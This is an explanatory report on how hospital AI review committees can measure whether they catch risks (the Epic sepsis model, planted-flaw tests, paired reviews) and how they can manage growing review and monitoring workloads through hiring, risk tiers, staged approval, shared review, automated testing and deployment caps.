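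### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of what local testing can reveal is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic, also makes the electronic record system that about half of American hospitals use, so those hospitals could adopt the model without buying from a new vendor, and hundreds did.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They set the alert threshold within the range Epic recommended. The table shows their results as numbers of hospital stays, some of them calculated from the others.

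| | Patient developed sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 percent of its alerts were for patients who developed it, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Wong and colleagues also found that the model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent, and Epic reported 76 to 83 percent in its own documents.

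Epic objected that the study was hypothetical and left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Tuning the threshold would have had limited benefit, because lowering it catches more cases but sets off more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use, according to the health news site STAT. A further study from Michigan, which Kamran and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, suggests why the original could look better than it was. On the same kind of comparison, the model scored 87 percent when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53 percent when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Much of the time, the model was apparently picking up signs that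 doctors already suspected sepsis.

A weak model can still be useful. In a randomised trial published by Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, patients in one emergency department received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the Epic model's alerts. The alerts went to people who were ready to act on them, which may have mattered more than the model's overall accuracy.

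Wong and colleagues tested only a model, so their results are not evidence that a review committee had examined it and missed the problem. Many hospitals may have switched it on without any review. Readers can still work out which review step could have revealed the weakness.

Reading the vendor's summary, which contained the flattering figures, probably would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer with technical training might have asked whether the model was learning from treatment instead of illness. Hussein and colleagues describe a similar problem in a public set of chest images, where 80 percent of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. A model trained on those images may learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

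Testing the model on the hospital's own past records is the step most likely to have worked, and 100 sepsis cases can be enough. If a model catches 33 of 100 patients with sepsis, its true detection rate is very likely between 24 and 43 percent, so the hospital can tell that it misses most of them. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month, so it would reach 100 in less than two weeks. A hospital with a twentieth of the patients would need more than eight months, unless it could run the model on older records. Small hospitals have fewer people to do the test and need data from a longer period.

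Running the model silently before launch would have given similar information and shown how many alerts nurses should expect. Monitoring after launch would quickly have revealed the false alarms, since staff complain about those. Missed cases are harder to find, because someone has to identify the patients who developed sepsis without an alert.

### Planted flaws

The most direct way to tell whether reviewers catch risks is to submit a proposal with a known flaw and see whether they find it. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, describes how investigators for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested three commercial institutional review boards (IRBs) this way. They invented a company, a researcher with forged credentials and a risky device for use after surgery, then asked the boards to approve tests on people.

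One board approved the study unanimously, and its minutes called the device "probably very safe". The board had not checked the false claim that federal regulators had cleared the device, although a search of a public database would have shown no clearance. Another board asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the proposal, which did not exist. A member of the third board called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

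With a result of two boards out of three, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent, so the sample is too small to estimate it. The investigators had also picked boards with light paperwork, which may have made approval more likely. The exercise does show that a board could approve a dangerous study by taking the applicant's word for a fact it could have looked up.

An AI committee could do something similar by taking an old submission and adding a fault, such as testing the model on patients from its training data. It seems sensible to tell members that test submissions happen, but not when, and to tell one executive which ones are false so that nobody installs them. The tests also use scarce time, since five a year would take 14 percent of the capacity of a committee that can review 36 systems.

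Even ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate. If the committee finds seven, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. The result also applies only to the kinds of flaw that the tester thought to plant, and not to systems that staff never submit for review.

### Incidents traced back to the file

When an AI system causes harm, someone can check the review file to find which step failed. Suppose a health system traces 20 incidents and finds that 11 involved AI systems the committee had never seen, 6 involved risks it had missed and 3 involved warnings that managers had ignored. More training for members could have helped only with the 6 missed risks, so getting more AI systems to the committee for review should probably come first.

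Kutz's testimony describes one such case, in which a 47-year-old man died in 2002 during a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever, kidney failure and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the IRB had not made sure that participants heard about them. Federal investigators later found that the board had repeatedly broken the rules and supervised the trial poorly.

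Tracing incidents takes little work when there are few of them, and it examines harm that actually happened. However, it cannot produce a detection rate, because a risk that the committee caught and the project team fixed never becomes an incident. It also misses harm that nobody connects with the AI system. For example, a patient whose sepsis the model failed to flag looks like any other patient with sepsis. Hindsight is also a problem, because a warning sign in the file looks much more obvious to someone who knows the outcome.

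The method works only if the file lists the risks that reviewers considered, including those they accepted. If the file contains only the word "approved", nobody can tell later whether the committee missed a risk or knowingly accepted it.

### Two reviews of the same system

The third method is to have two teams review the same system without consulting each other, then compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 serious risks and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different risks.

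The overlap gives an estimate of how many they both missed, just as the overlap between network records and a staff survey did for missing AI tools. The second team found half of the first team's 12 risks, so its 10 should be about half of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

That leaves 20 − 16 = 4 risks that neither team found, and puts the first team's detection rate at 12/20 = 60 percent and the second team's at 10/20 = 50 percent.

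The calculation assumes that a risk found by one team is no more likely than other risks to be found by the second. In practice, both teams will probably notice a missing privacy agreement and overlook a bias that appears only in records nobody has analysed. Suppose the system has 30 risks, 10 of which cannot be found by reading the documents. Two teams that read only the documents could still produce lists of 12 and 10 risks with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20. Together they would have missed 14 risks, not the 4 that the estimate implies, and the first team's true detection rate would be 40 percent.

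More generally, let N be the true number of risks, and let a and b be the shares that the two teams find. If their findings were unrelated, the share on both lists would be ab. Shared strengths and blind spots raise it to ab + c, where c is positive, and the estimate becomes:

estimated total = N × ab / (ab + c)

This estimate is always less than N. In the example with 30 risks, a is 0.4, b is one-third and the overlap is 6/30, or 0.2. So ab is about 0.133, and c, the overlap minus ab, is about 0.067. The estimate is 30 × 0.133 / 0.2 = 20.

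The estimate is also uncertain because the numbers are small. It would be 24 with 5 shared risks instead of 6, and about 17 with 7. Before counting, someone also has to decide whether "nurses may trust the drafts too much" and "no check on errors" are the same risk, and remove false alarms from both lists.

In the 1990s, a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments had pairs of reviewers reread the documents for 125 studies that federal agencies had already approved and funded, according to National Academies Press. About two-thirds of the studies involved radiation. The reviewers gave 14 percent of the studies one of the two worst ratings for ethical concerns. Some of those ratings may reflect poor paperwork rather than poor treatment of participants, but the committee found possible problems in approved work without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

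A second review doubles the hours for each system, so a volunteer committee could do this for only a few systems a year. It should choose them at random from all the systems it has approved, since picking the worrying ones would misrepresent its usual detection rate. The second team should also have information that the first lacked, such as an analysis of local records or a day spent watching nurses use the system, so that it is more likely to find what the first team could not see. But if the two teams look for very different things, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total number of risks may be too high. For example, lists of 12 and 10 risks with only 2 in common would give an estimate of 60. In that case, the 20 different risks that the teams found are more useful than the estimate, and the committee should first study the 8 that only the second team found.

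## Reviewing more AI systems than a committee can read

Most of the health systems in Elion's 2025 survey received four to six new AI submissions a month, and half finalised fewer than three decisions. Submissions outnumbered decisions by nearly three to two. Elion has a commercial reason to stress the gap, but even a smaller gap would add to the backlog each month.

Suppose a committee receives five submissions a month and decides three. The backlog grows by two systems a month, so 24 are waiting after a year. A team that joins the queue then will wait eight months for an answer. A one-time effort to clear all 24 would help only temporarily, because the backlog would reach 24 again a year later.

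In a real hospital the queue would probably stop growing sooner, because some project teams would give up and others would start without approval. A shrinking backlog is therefore a good sign only if the committee has decided the cases that left it.

### Monitoring takes over the hours

Approving a system also creates monitoring work that continues for as long as the system is in use. Suppose a hospital's review body has 300 hours a month, or about one and three-quarter full-time posts. It approves five systems a month after 40-hour reviews, which leaves 100 hours for monitoring. If each system in use needs two hours of monitoring a month, those 100 hours are fully used once 50 systems are approved, which takes ten months. After that, each new approval takes two hours a month away from reviews.

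The table continues the example, assuming that monitoring comes first, every proposal passes and the hospital retires nothing.

| Time since the start | Systems in use | Monitoring hours a month | Hours left for reviews | New reviews a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 5 |
| 10 months | 50 | 100 | 200 | 5 |
| 2 years | 101 | 202 | 98 | 2.4 |
| 3 years | 124 | 247 | 53 | 1.3 |

Reviewing each of the 260 AI tools on CommonSpirit's dashboard for two hours a month would take 520 hours, or three full-time posts, not including reviews of new proposals.

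Health systems seem to have planned poorly for this work. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports on a July meeting of about 50 executives, faculty and sponsors in Los Angeles. One leader described radiology tools that move urgent scans to the top of the list. Each tool required training for doctors and new compliance work, and every missed alert could have legal consequences. The business case that got the tools approved included none of these costs. The meeting was small and some attendees were sponsors, but the executives had little to gain from admitting they had left out a cost.

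Matching the monitoring to the risk saves some time. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) suggests that lower-risk tools may need only simple user feedback, such as a thumbs-down button, and an occasional review. But the saving may be modest, because high-risk systems probably take most of the hours already. If 80 percent of systems are low-risk and need half an hour each a month, and the other 20 percent need eight hours each, the average is two hours per system. Dropping all monitoring of the low-risk group would save only a fifth of the total time.

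Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to watch vendors' updates closely and say a change may call for a new review. If 50 systems each have one update a year that takes ten hours to check, that adds about 42 hours of work a month.

### When the load compounds

The examples so far assume that submissions arrive at a steady rate. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, works out what happens when reviewers' work grows by a percentage each year. The paper is mainly about patent offices, courts and journals, where people can use AI to produce far more material than before. It defines the load on reviewers as:

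load = number of submissions × reviewer hours that each one needs

Both parts can grow. If submissions rise by 20 percent a year and each takes 10 percent longer to review, the load rises by 32 percent (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32). Hiring and training, on the other hand, tend to add a similar number of hours each year. Naito proves that the load must then exceed capacity eventually, however much time the reviewers have to spare at the start. The two are equal after t years, when:

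(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

Here g is the yearly growth of the load, s is the starting capacity divided by the starting load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the starting capacity.

Consider a committee that starts with twice the hours it needs and adds 10 percent of its original hours every year.

| Change | Growth of load | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% a year | 3.9 |
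| Double the starting hours | 30% a year | 7.4 |
| Halve the growth of the load | 15% a year | 9.9 |

Doubling the staff is expensive and delays the point at which the load exceeds capacity by three and a half years, while halving the load's growth delays it by six. Slower growth helps more because it lightens the load in every later year, whereas doubling the staff raises capacity only once.

Naito applies the argument only where errors can cause severe harm, no mechanical check can establish that a submission is correct, a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and the group of people who can submit is open. AI-assisted diagnosis by a hospital's fixed medical staff does not meet the last condition. The number of diagnoses depends on the hospital's caseload, which the hospital controls, so extra staff and better tools may keep up.

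A hospital's AI committee falls somewhere in between. Only employees propose systems, and executives can tell them to propose fewer. But vendors decide how many AI features to add to software the hospital already owns, and staff can easily invent new uses for a chatbot. The equation holds for any committee whose load grows by a constant percentage while its capacity grows by a constant amount. However, no load grows at 30 percent a year forever, and nobody seems to have measured how fast the load on hospital AI committees is growing.

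Overloaded reviewers may also keep up by doing worse work, in which case no backlog appears. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### Paid core staff

Hiring is the simplest remedy. A full-time reviewer has about 173 hours a month, enough for four 40-hour reviews. The committee that receives five submissions a month and decides three could then decide seven, which would clear its backlog of 24 in a year. In the monitoring example, the same hire would delay the shortage of reviewer time for new reviews by about 17 months.

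The main drawback is that a hospital has to keep hiring for as long as its use of AI grows. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, told the Los Angeles meeting that its IT workforce had grown from under 300 before a new records system arrived in 2013 to over 1,000. That is roughly 10 percent a year for 13 years, which shows that a hospital can sustain growth in its technical workforce, but staff growing at that rate would still fall behind a workload growing at 30 percent. Payments to the hospital had not risen to cover the cost, and McCaney asked how health systems could sustain it without federal money like the funding that helped pay for electronic records.

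### Risk tiers

Risk tiers let a committee spend its time on the systems most likely to do harm. Joyce and colleagues describe how a central workgroup at Bryan Health sorts proposals and decides which need a full review. In that review, five smaller groups (clinical, IT and security, legal, quality, and data analytics) each answer 12 questions about the proposal, and the central group combines their answers into one risk profile. Nothing published shows how many proposals skip the full review or how many of those later cause problems.

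Whether tiers help depends on how well the committee sorts systems by risk. Suppose it has 1,200 hours to review 100 systems, 10 of which are seriously risky. It could spend 12 hours on each system and find 40 percent of the risks. Or it could spend 40 hours on each of 30 systems, find 70 percent of the risks in those, and leave the rest unexamined.

| Plan | Risky systems reviewed | Share noticed | Risky systems found |
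|---|---|---|---|
| Brief review of all 100 | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Full review of 30, good sorting | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| Full review of 30, poor sorting | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| Full review of 30, chosen at random | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |

The full reviews find more risky systems than brief reviews only if the top tier contains at least six of the ten (4 / 0.7 = 5.7). Choosing at random would put three there on average, so the sorting has to do about twice as well as chance. Sorting that puts five there is better than chance, but the full reviews would still find fewer risky systems than brief reviews. The example also assumes that sorting takes no time. At one hour per system, it would take 100 hours, leaving time for only 27 full reviews.

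Sorting is hard because a system can look harmless on an intake form. Many people would assign note-summarising software to a low tier. Rob Allen, the chief executive of Intermountain, told an American Hospital Association meeting about one such tool that summarised a nurse's note about housekeeping staff preparing a room as the care team having "cleaned the patient". That mistake was harmless, but the same tool could misreport a dose. Joyce and colleagues advise treating tools based on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a meaningful risk whenever their use is clinical or close to it. That seems prudent, but it would put much of a hospital's new software in the top tier, so sorting would save less time.

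The project team usually fills in the form and has a reason to make the system sound simple. A short list of facts that someone else can check, such as whether the output reaches a patient's record, is harder to misrepresent than how risky the system is. Tiers also go out of date. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting AI agents by risk, recommends reassessing a tool when it connects to new software, is deployed differently or gains access to more data.

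Spot checks of the low tier can show whether the sorting works, but they take a lot of time. In the poor-sorting case, five risky systems sit among the 70 that nobody reviewed. Ten full reviews picked at random from those 70 would use 400 hours, a third of the budget, and would have a 45 percent chance of missing all five. Checking which tier a system had been placed in after it is involved in an incident would take much less time.

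### Delegation to domain teams

A central committee can also let the departments that use AI do more of the reviewing. Intermountain's domain teams aim to decide on an idea within 30 days. The American Hospital Association reports this target but not how often the teams meet it. The committee that receives five proposals a month and decides three would exceed a 30-day wait after six weeks, once its backlog passed three systems. Each Intermountain team also sets priorities within its own domain, so a clinical proposal does not compete with a billing proposal for the same reviewers.

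Delegation mostly shifts review hours from central reviewers to domain teams rather than saving them. Suppose a domain team does the 40-hour review and a central reviewer spends eight hours checking it. Five reviews a month then take 40 central hours instead of 200, but the hospital spends 240 hours in total. The extra 40 hours may be worthwhile if the domain team knows the work better. But its members also have other jobs, so if the hospital doesn't release time for them to do reviews, the shortage moves to the domain team, where it is less visible.

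Joyce and colleagues recommend dividing the work, which would make it harder for a team to approve a tool it wants without proper scrutiny. The team deploying the tool lists the risks, supplies the local test results and proposes a monitoring plan. A separate governance team, with no members in common if possible, then reviews this material and reports to the main committee. A large health system can probably staff both teams, but in a small hospital the one person who understands the software may have to serve on both.

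Separate domain teams can also miss a risk when a tool belongs to more than one domain. A tool that suggests billing codes from a doctor's notes belongs to both clinical care and finance, and each team may assume the other has checked it. Bryan Health avoids this by having all five groups look at the same proposal, but this takes more hours.

### Approval that widens in stages

Under staged approval, the amount of evidence required grows with the number of people who use a tool. Duke University's health system does this for Scout, software that searches a patient's record and answers questions with links to the source. Users can save an instruction, such as a request for a particular kind of summary, as a "SmartTask" and reuse it with other patients. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, describe four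 stages:

| Users | Evidence needed | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every output | The user |
| About 1–5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases | Local team |
| About 6–20 | At least 30 runs, also assessed for safety, plus teaching material | Local team, with central review |
| Everyone eligible | Continuing automated checks, with major findings reported | Governance body |

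By August 2026 Duke's staff had saved 752 SmartTasks and used them 15,322 times, but only two had been approved for the whole health system. Spending 40 hours reviewing each one would have taken about 30,000 hours, or 15 people working full-time for a year. Most of that time would have been wasted on instructions that only one doctor uses.

The evaluations also caught at least one dangerous fault. In April 2026, clinicians testing a SmartTask for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. Duke changed the instruction to tell the model to copy medication details word for word, then built the rule into Scout, so one review protected every user. No faulty output from the task had reached a patient's chart.

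Yeh and colleagues say nobody has independently validated the thresholds, which are less demanding than they look. If each case simply passes or fails, a SmartTask has to pass all five cases to exceed 85 percent. One that fails for a fifth of patients would still pass all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Even 30 runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10 percent. The first stage relies on users to check every output, but Joyce and colleagues warn that people tend to trust automated answers too much.

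The scheme also covers only SmartTasks, which accounted for 19 percent of all requests to Scout. About 27 percent were instructions that users reused without saving them to the library, and the rest were neither. Duke logs every request, so it can at least trace who received a faulty answer.

Staging worked at Duke, but the product had already been through a randomised trial, a four-month security and governance review, and confirmation by the committee for clinical algorithms. Duke's innovation institute built Scout, runs it and wrote the study. A hospital that buys software from a vendor may not get the logs it would need to do the same.

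### Review shared between organisations

Hundreds of hospitals buy the same AI products, so reviewing each product once for all of them could save a lot of time. American institutional review boards (IRBs) have tried this on a large scale. Previously, every hospital's IRB separately reviewed the same multi-site study, which *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* describes as inefficient and duplicative, with boards sometimes contradicting one another. According to *Ten years of Central IRB review*, the National Institutes of Health required a single IRB for multi-site studies from 2018, and the Department of Health and Human Services followed in 2020. The Food and Drug Administration proposed a similar rule in 2022, but BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reports that a single board for multi-site industry trials still needed formal rulemaking in June 2026.

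The rules have saved less work than their supporters hoped. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 workshop where 63 guests from 47 institutions discussed what had gone wrong. Most hospitals that relied on another board still required their own internal review, and some of these reviews were nearly as thorough as the one they were supposed to replace. They did this because a hospital remains responsible for research on its premises and has to know whether it has the nurses and equipment for it. But the participants thought many hospitals did far more than they needed to.

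Research teams also had to start relaying messages between the central board and every site. The central board often lacked local knowledge. It might not know that one state's law forbade part of a study, or that a treatment it considered standard was unusual at some hospitals. Low-risk studies may even have taken longer to approve, since most institutions had been approving them in under two weeks.

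These views come from people who run review offices, and some of them may have preferred the old system. The workshop did not measure time. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, written by a critic of the boards, cites later studies that also found that burdens had persisted or increased.

The same problems would affect AI review. Suppose ten hospitals each review the same AI system, spending 25 hours on matters common to all of them, such as the vendor's tests and security, and 15 hours on local ones. Ten separate reviews take 400 hours. If the hospitals share the common part, the total falls to 25 + 10 × 15 = 175 hours, or 225 if each hospital spends another five hours on coordination. But if each hospital distrusts the shared review and repeats all of it, the total is 425 hours even without coordination, more than if they had never cooperated.

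Standing partnerships probably work better than new arrangements for each product. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, about a national clinical trials network, reports that research teams became measurably better at the process with experience, but that planners gave too little attention to its real costs. StrokeNet, a stroke research network with 27 regional centres, has used one central board since 2013.

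Hospitals cannot share local validation in the same way, but they can share monitoring data. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations and reports back to each. According to Joyce and colleagues, it can identify broad trends faster than any single organisation. Sharing data would help small hospitals most, because they see too few cases to learn quickly on their own. Hospitals may hesitate to share records of harm that could be used against them in court, so Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protection for those that do.

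A mistake in a shared review also affects more hospitals. If ten hospitals review a product separately, one committee has a fair chance of finding a flaw the others miss and warning them. If all ten rely on one shared review that misses the flaw, they all install the product.

### Automated tests and AI-assisted review

Software can run the same tests on every new version of a system, which people rarely have time to do. The best cost figures come from Hyperscribe, a tool that listens to medical appointments and updates the patient's record. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) built a test from 823 cases, most of them real appointments, in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. For each case, two clinicians wrote a rubric listing what a good note should contain. Software then scored Hyperscribe's notes against the rubrics.

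Twenty clinicians worked 919 hours over five months on rubrics that cost about $29.50 each. An AI model wrote one rubric per case for about two cents each. Once the rubrics were written, testing a new version by generating and scoring about 8,000 notes cost about $3,600 in computing. A hospital whose vendor updates a product four times a year would spend about $14,400 a year on these tests, which would take very little of the committee's time.

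The median score rose from 84 to 95 percent over seven versions, mostly when the developers switched to newer AI models. A committee that had reviewed only the first version would have underestimated the later ones. The median also doesn't show how poor the worst notes were. Even in the last version, a quarter of the notes scored 80 percent or less, and an average can't show whether the missing part was a greeting or an allergy.

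The two-cent figure compares only price, not quality. An AI-written rubric that omits the most dangerous error isn't worth using, however little it costs. Clinicians found treatment plans, where a mistake can do the most harm, especially hard to turn into scoring rules. The rubrics also could not detect that users were struggling with the buttons for pausing and stopping a recording, a problem discovered only because users complained. The study covers one product on one records platform, and several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, the company that developed it.

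Fewer than half of the health systems in UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) had a dedicated place to run such tests. Although 92 percent said they evaluated outside AI tools before use, the evaluations ranged from formal testing to limited pilots, so some were probably very light.

AI can also help monitor systems already in use. WellSpan Health has an AI assistant that handles over 140,000 patient calls a month, and its chief operating officer says a person reviews every interaction before the assistant gets more autonomy. At two minutes a call, reviewing one month's calls would take 27 full-time people, which few organisations could sustain for long or for many tools.

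A common compromise is to have one AI system screen another's output and pass the doubtful cases to people. If a tool produces 10,000 drafts a month and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 833 hours. If the screening system flags 2 percent, people need only about 17 hours to check the 200 flagged drafts. Duke uses an AI judge this way for Scout, and a person confirms every finding before anyone reports it as fact.

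Human confirmation removes false alarms, but it doesn't catch errors the screening system misses. Naito objects that if a person is accountable for the result, someone has to verify the AI verifier too. Checking a random sample of the drafts the system passed would probably miss rare errors. If one passed draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, a sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. Planting errors, like the flawed submissions that can test a committee, would be a better check, and Duke's dosing fault would be a good error to plant.

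Using AI to read the submissions themselves is less settled. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* asks which tasks research review boards can delegate to AI and how they should handle applications that AI helped to write. Checking that a form is complete and finding contradictions between documents seem safe to delegate. Letting AI decide the risk tier would save a hospital more time, but a mistake could mean that no person reviews a dangerous system.

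### Capping deployments at review capacity

The last remedy is to use no more AI systems than the organisation can review and monitor. The earlier review body with 300 hours a month has to divide them as follows:

300 = 40 × new reviews a month + 2 × systems in use

If the hospital keeps 50 systems, it can review five new ones a month, but it must also retire five a month. The average system would then last only ten months, which is too short for software on a contract of several years. With 100 systems, it can review 2.5 a month, and each lasts 40 months on average. A limit of about 100 would therefore suit a hospital that replaces its software every three or four years.

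A cap protects the quality of each review but does not shorten the queue. Naito shows that if demand keeps growing at a compound rate and reviewers' hours do not, reviewers have to take on a shrinking share of submissions or the backlog will grow without limit. Review bodies must then either ration openly or let reviews get worse. Naito simulated a design that limits submissions per person and requires an in-person wait for long or complicated ones. It delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. The growth rates were assumed, however, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if people learned to get around the waiting rule within about six years.

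People adapt to limits. When the European Patent Office began charging extra for long lists of claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A hospital department limited to submitting two systems a year could likewise present a dozen tools as one "platform". The committee would need to count the separate uses, as Duke does with its SmartTasks.

Staff may also respond to a cap by using AI without permission. At the Los Angeles meeting, a moderator asked who would be tempted to use a favourite personal AI tool at work if they could get away with it, and almost everyone raised a hand. City of Hope, a cancer centre, is trying to build an approved platform good enough to attract 80 to 90 percent of the one-off AI use that now happens outside its control, a target it has not yet reached. If it succeeds, its reviewers will have one large system to watch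 instead of many small ones.

A cap makes useful systems wait. CommonSpirit developed a tool for its emergency departments in Arizona that looks for signs that a patient is a victim of human trafficking, and its chief information officer wishes it could spread faster. A first-come, first-served queue might hold up that tool behind several that write marketing emails. Naito wants caps that work without judging the content of submissions, because that takes reviewers' time. But in a hospital, executives can rank proposals by their likely benefit before the safety reviewers see them. Intermountain first asks whether a proposal advances the organisation's mission, and drops those that do not.

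A hospital could also let a project exceed the cap if the project's budget covers its review. At the rates in these examples, a system in use for three years needs 40 hours of review before approval and 72 hours of monitoring afterward, nearly two-thirds of the total. If every business case had to include funding for all 112 hours, the committee's capacity would grow with the number of systems. Naito opposes letting submitters pay in money because the rich could buy their way through. That is less of a worry inside one hospital, where the same executives set every department's budget, although a tool that increases billing would still be easier to fund than one that helps patients who cannot pay.
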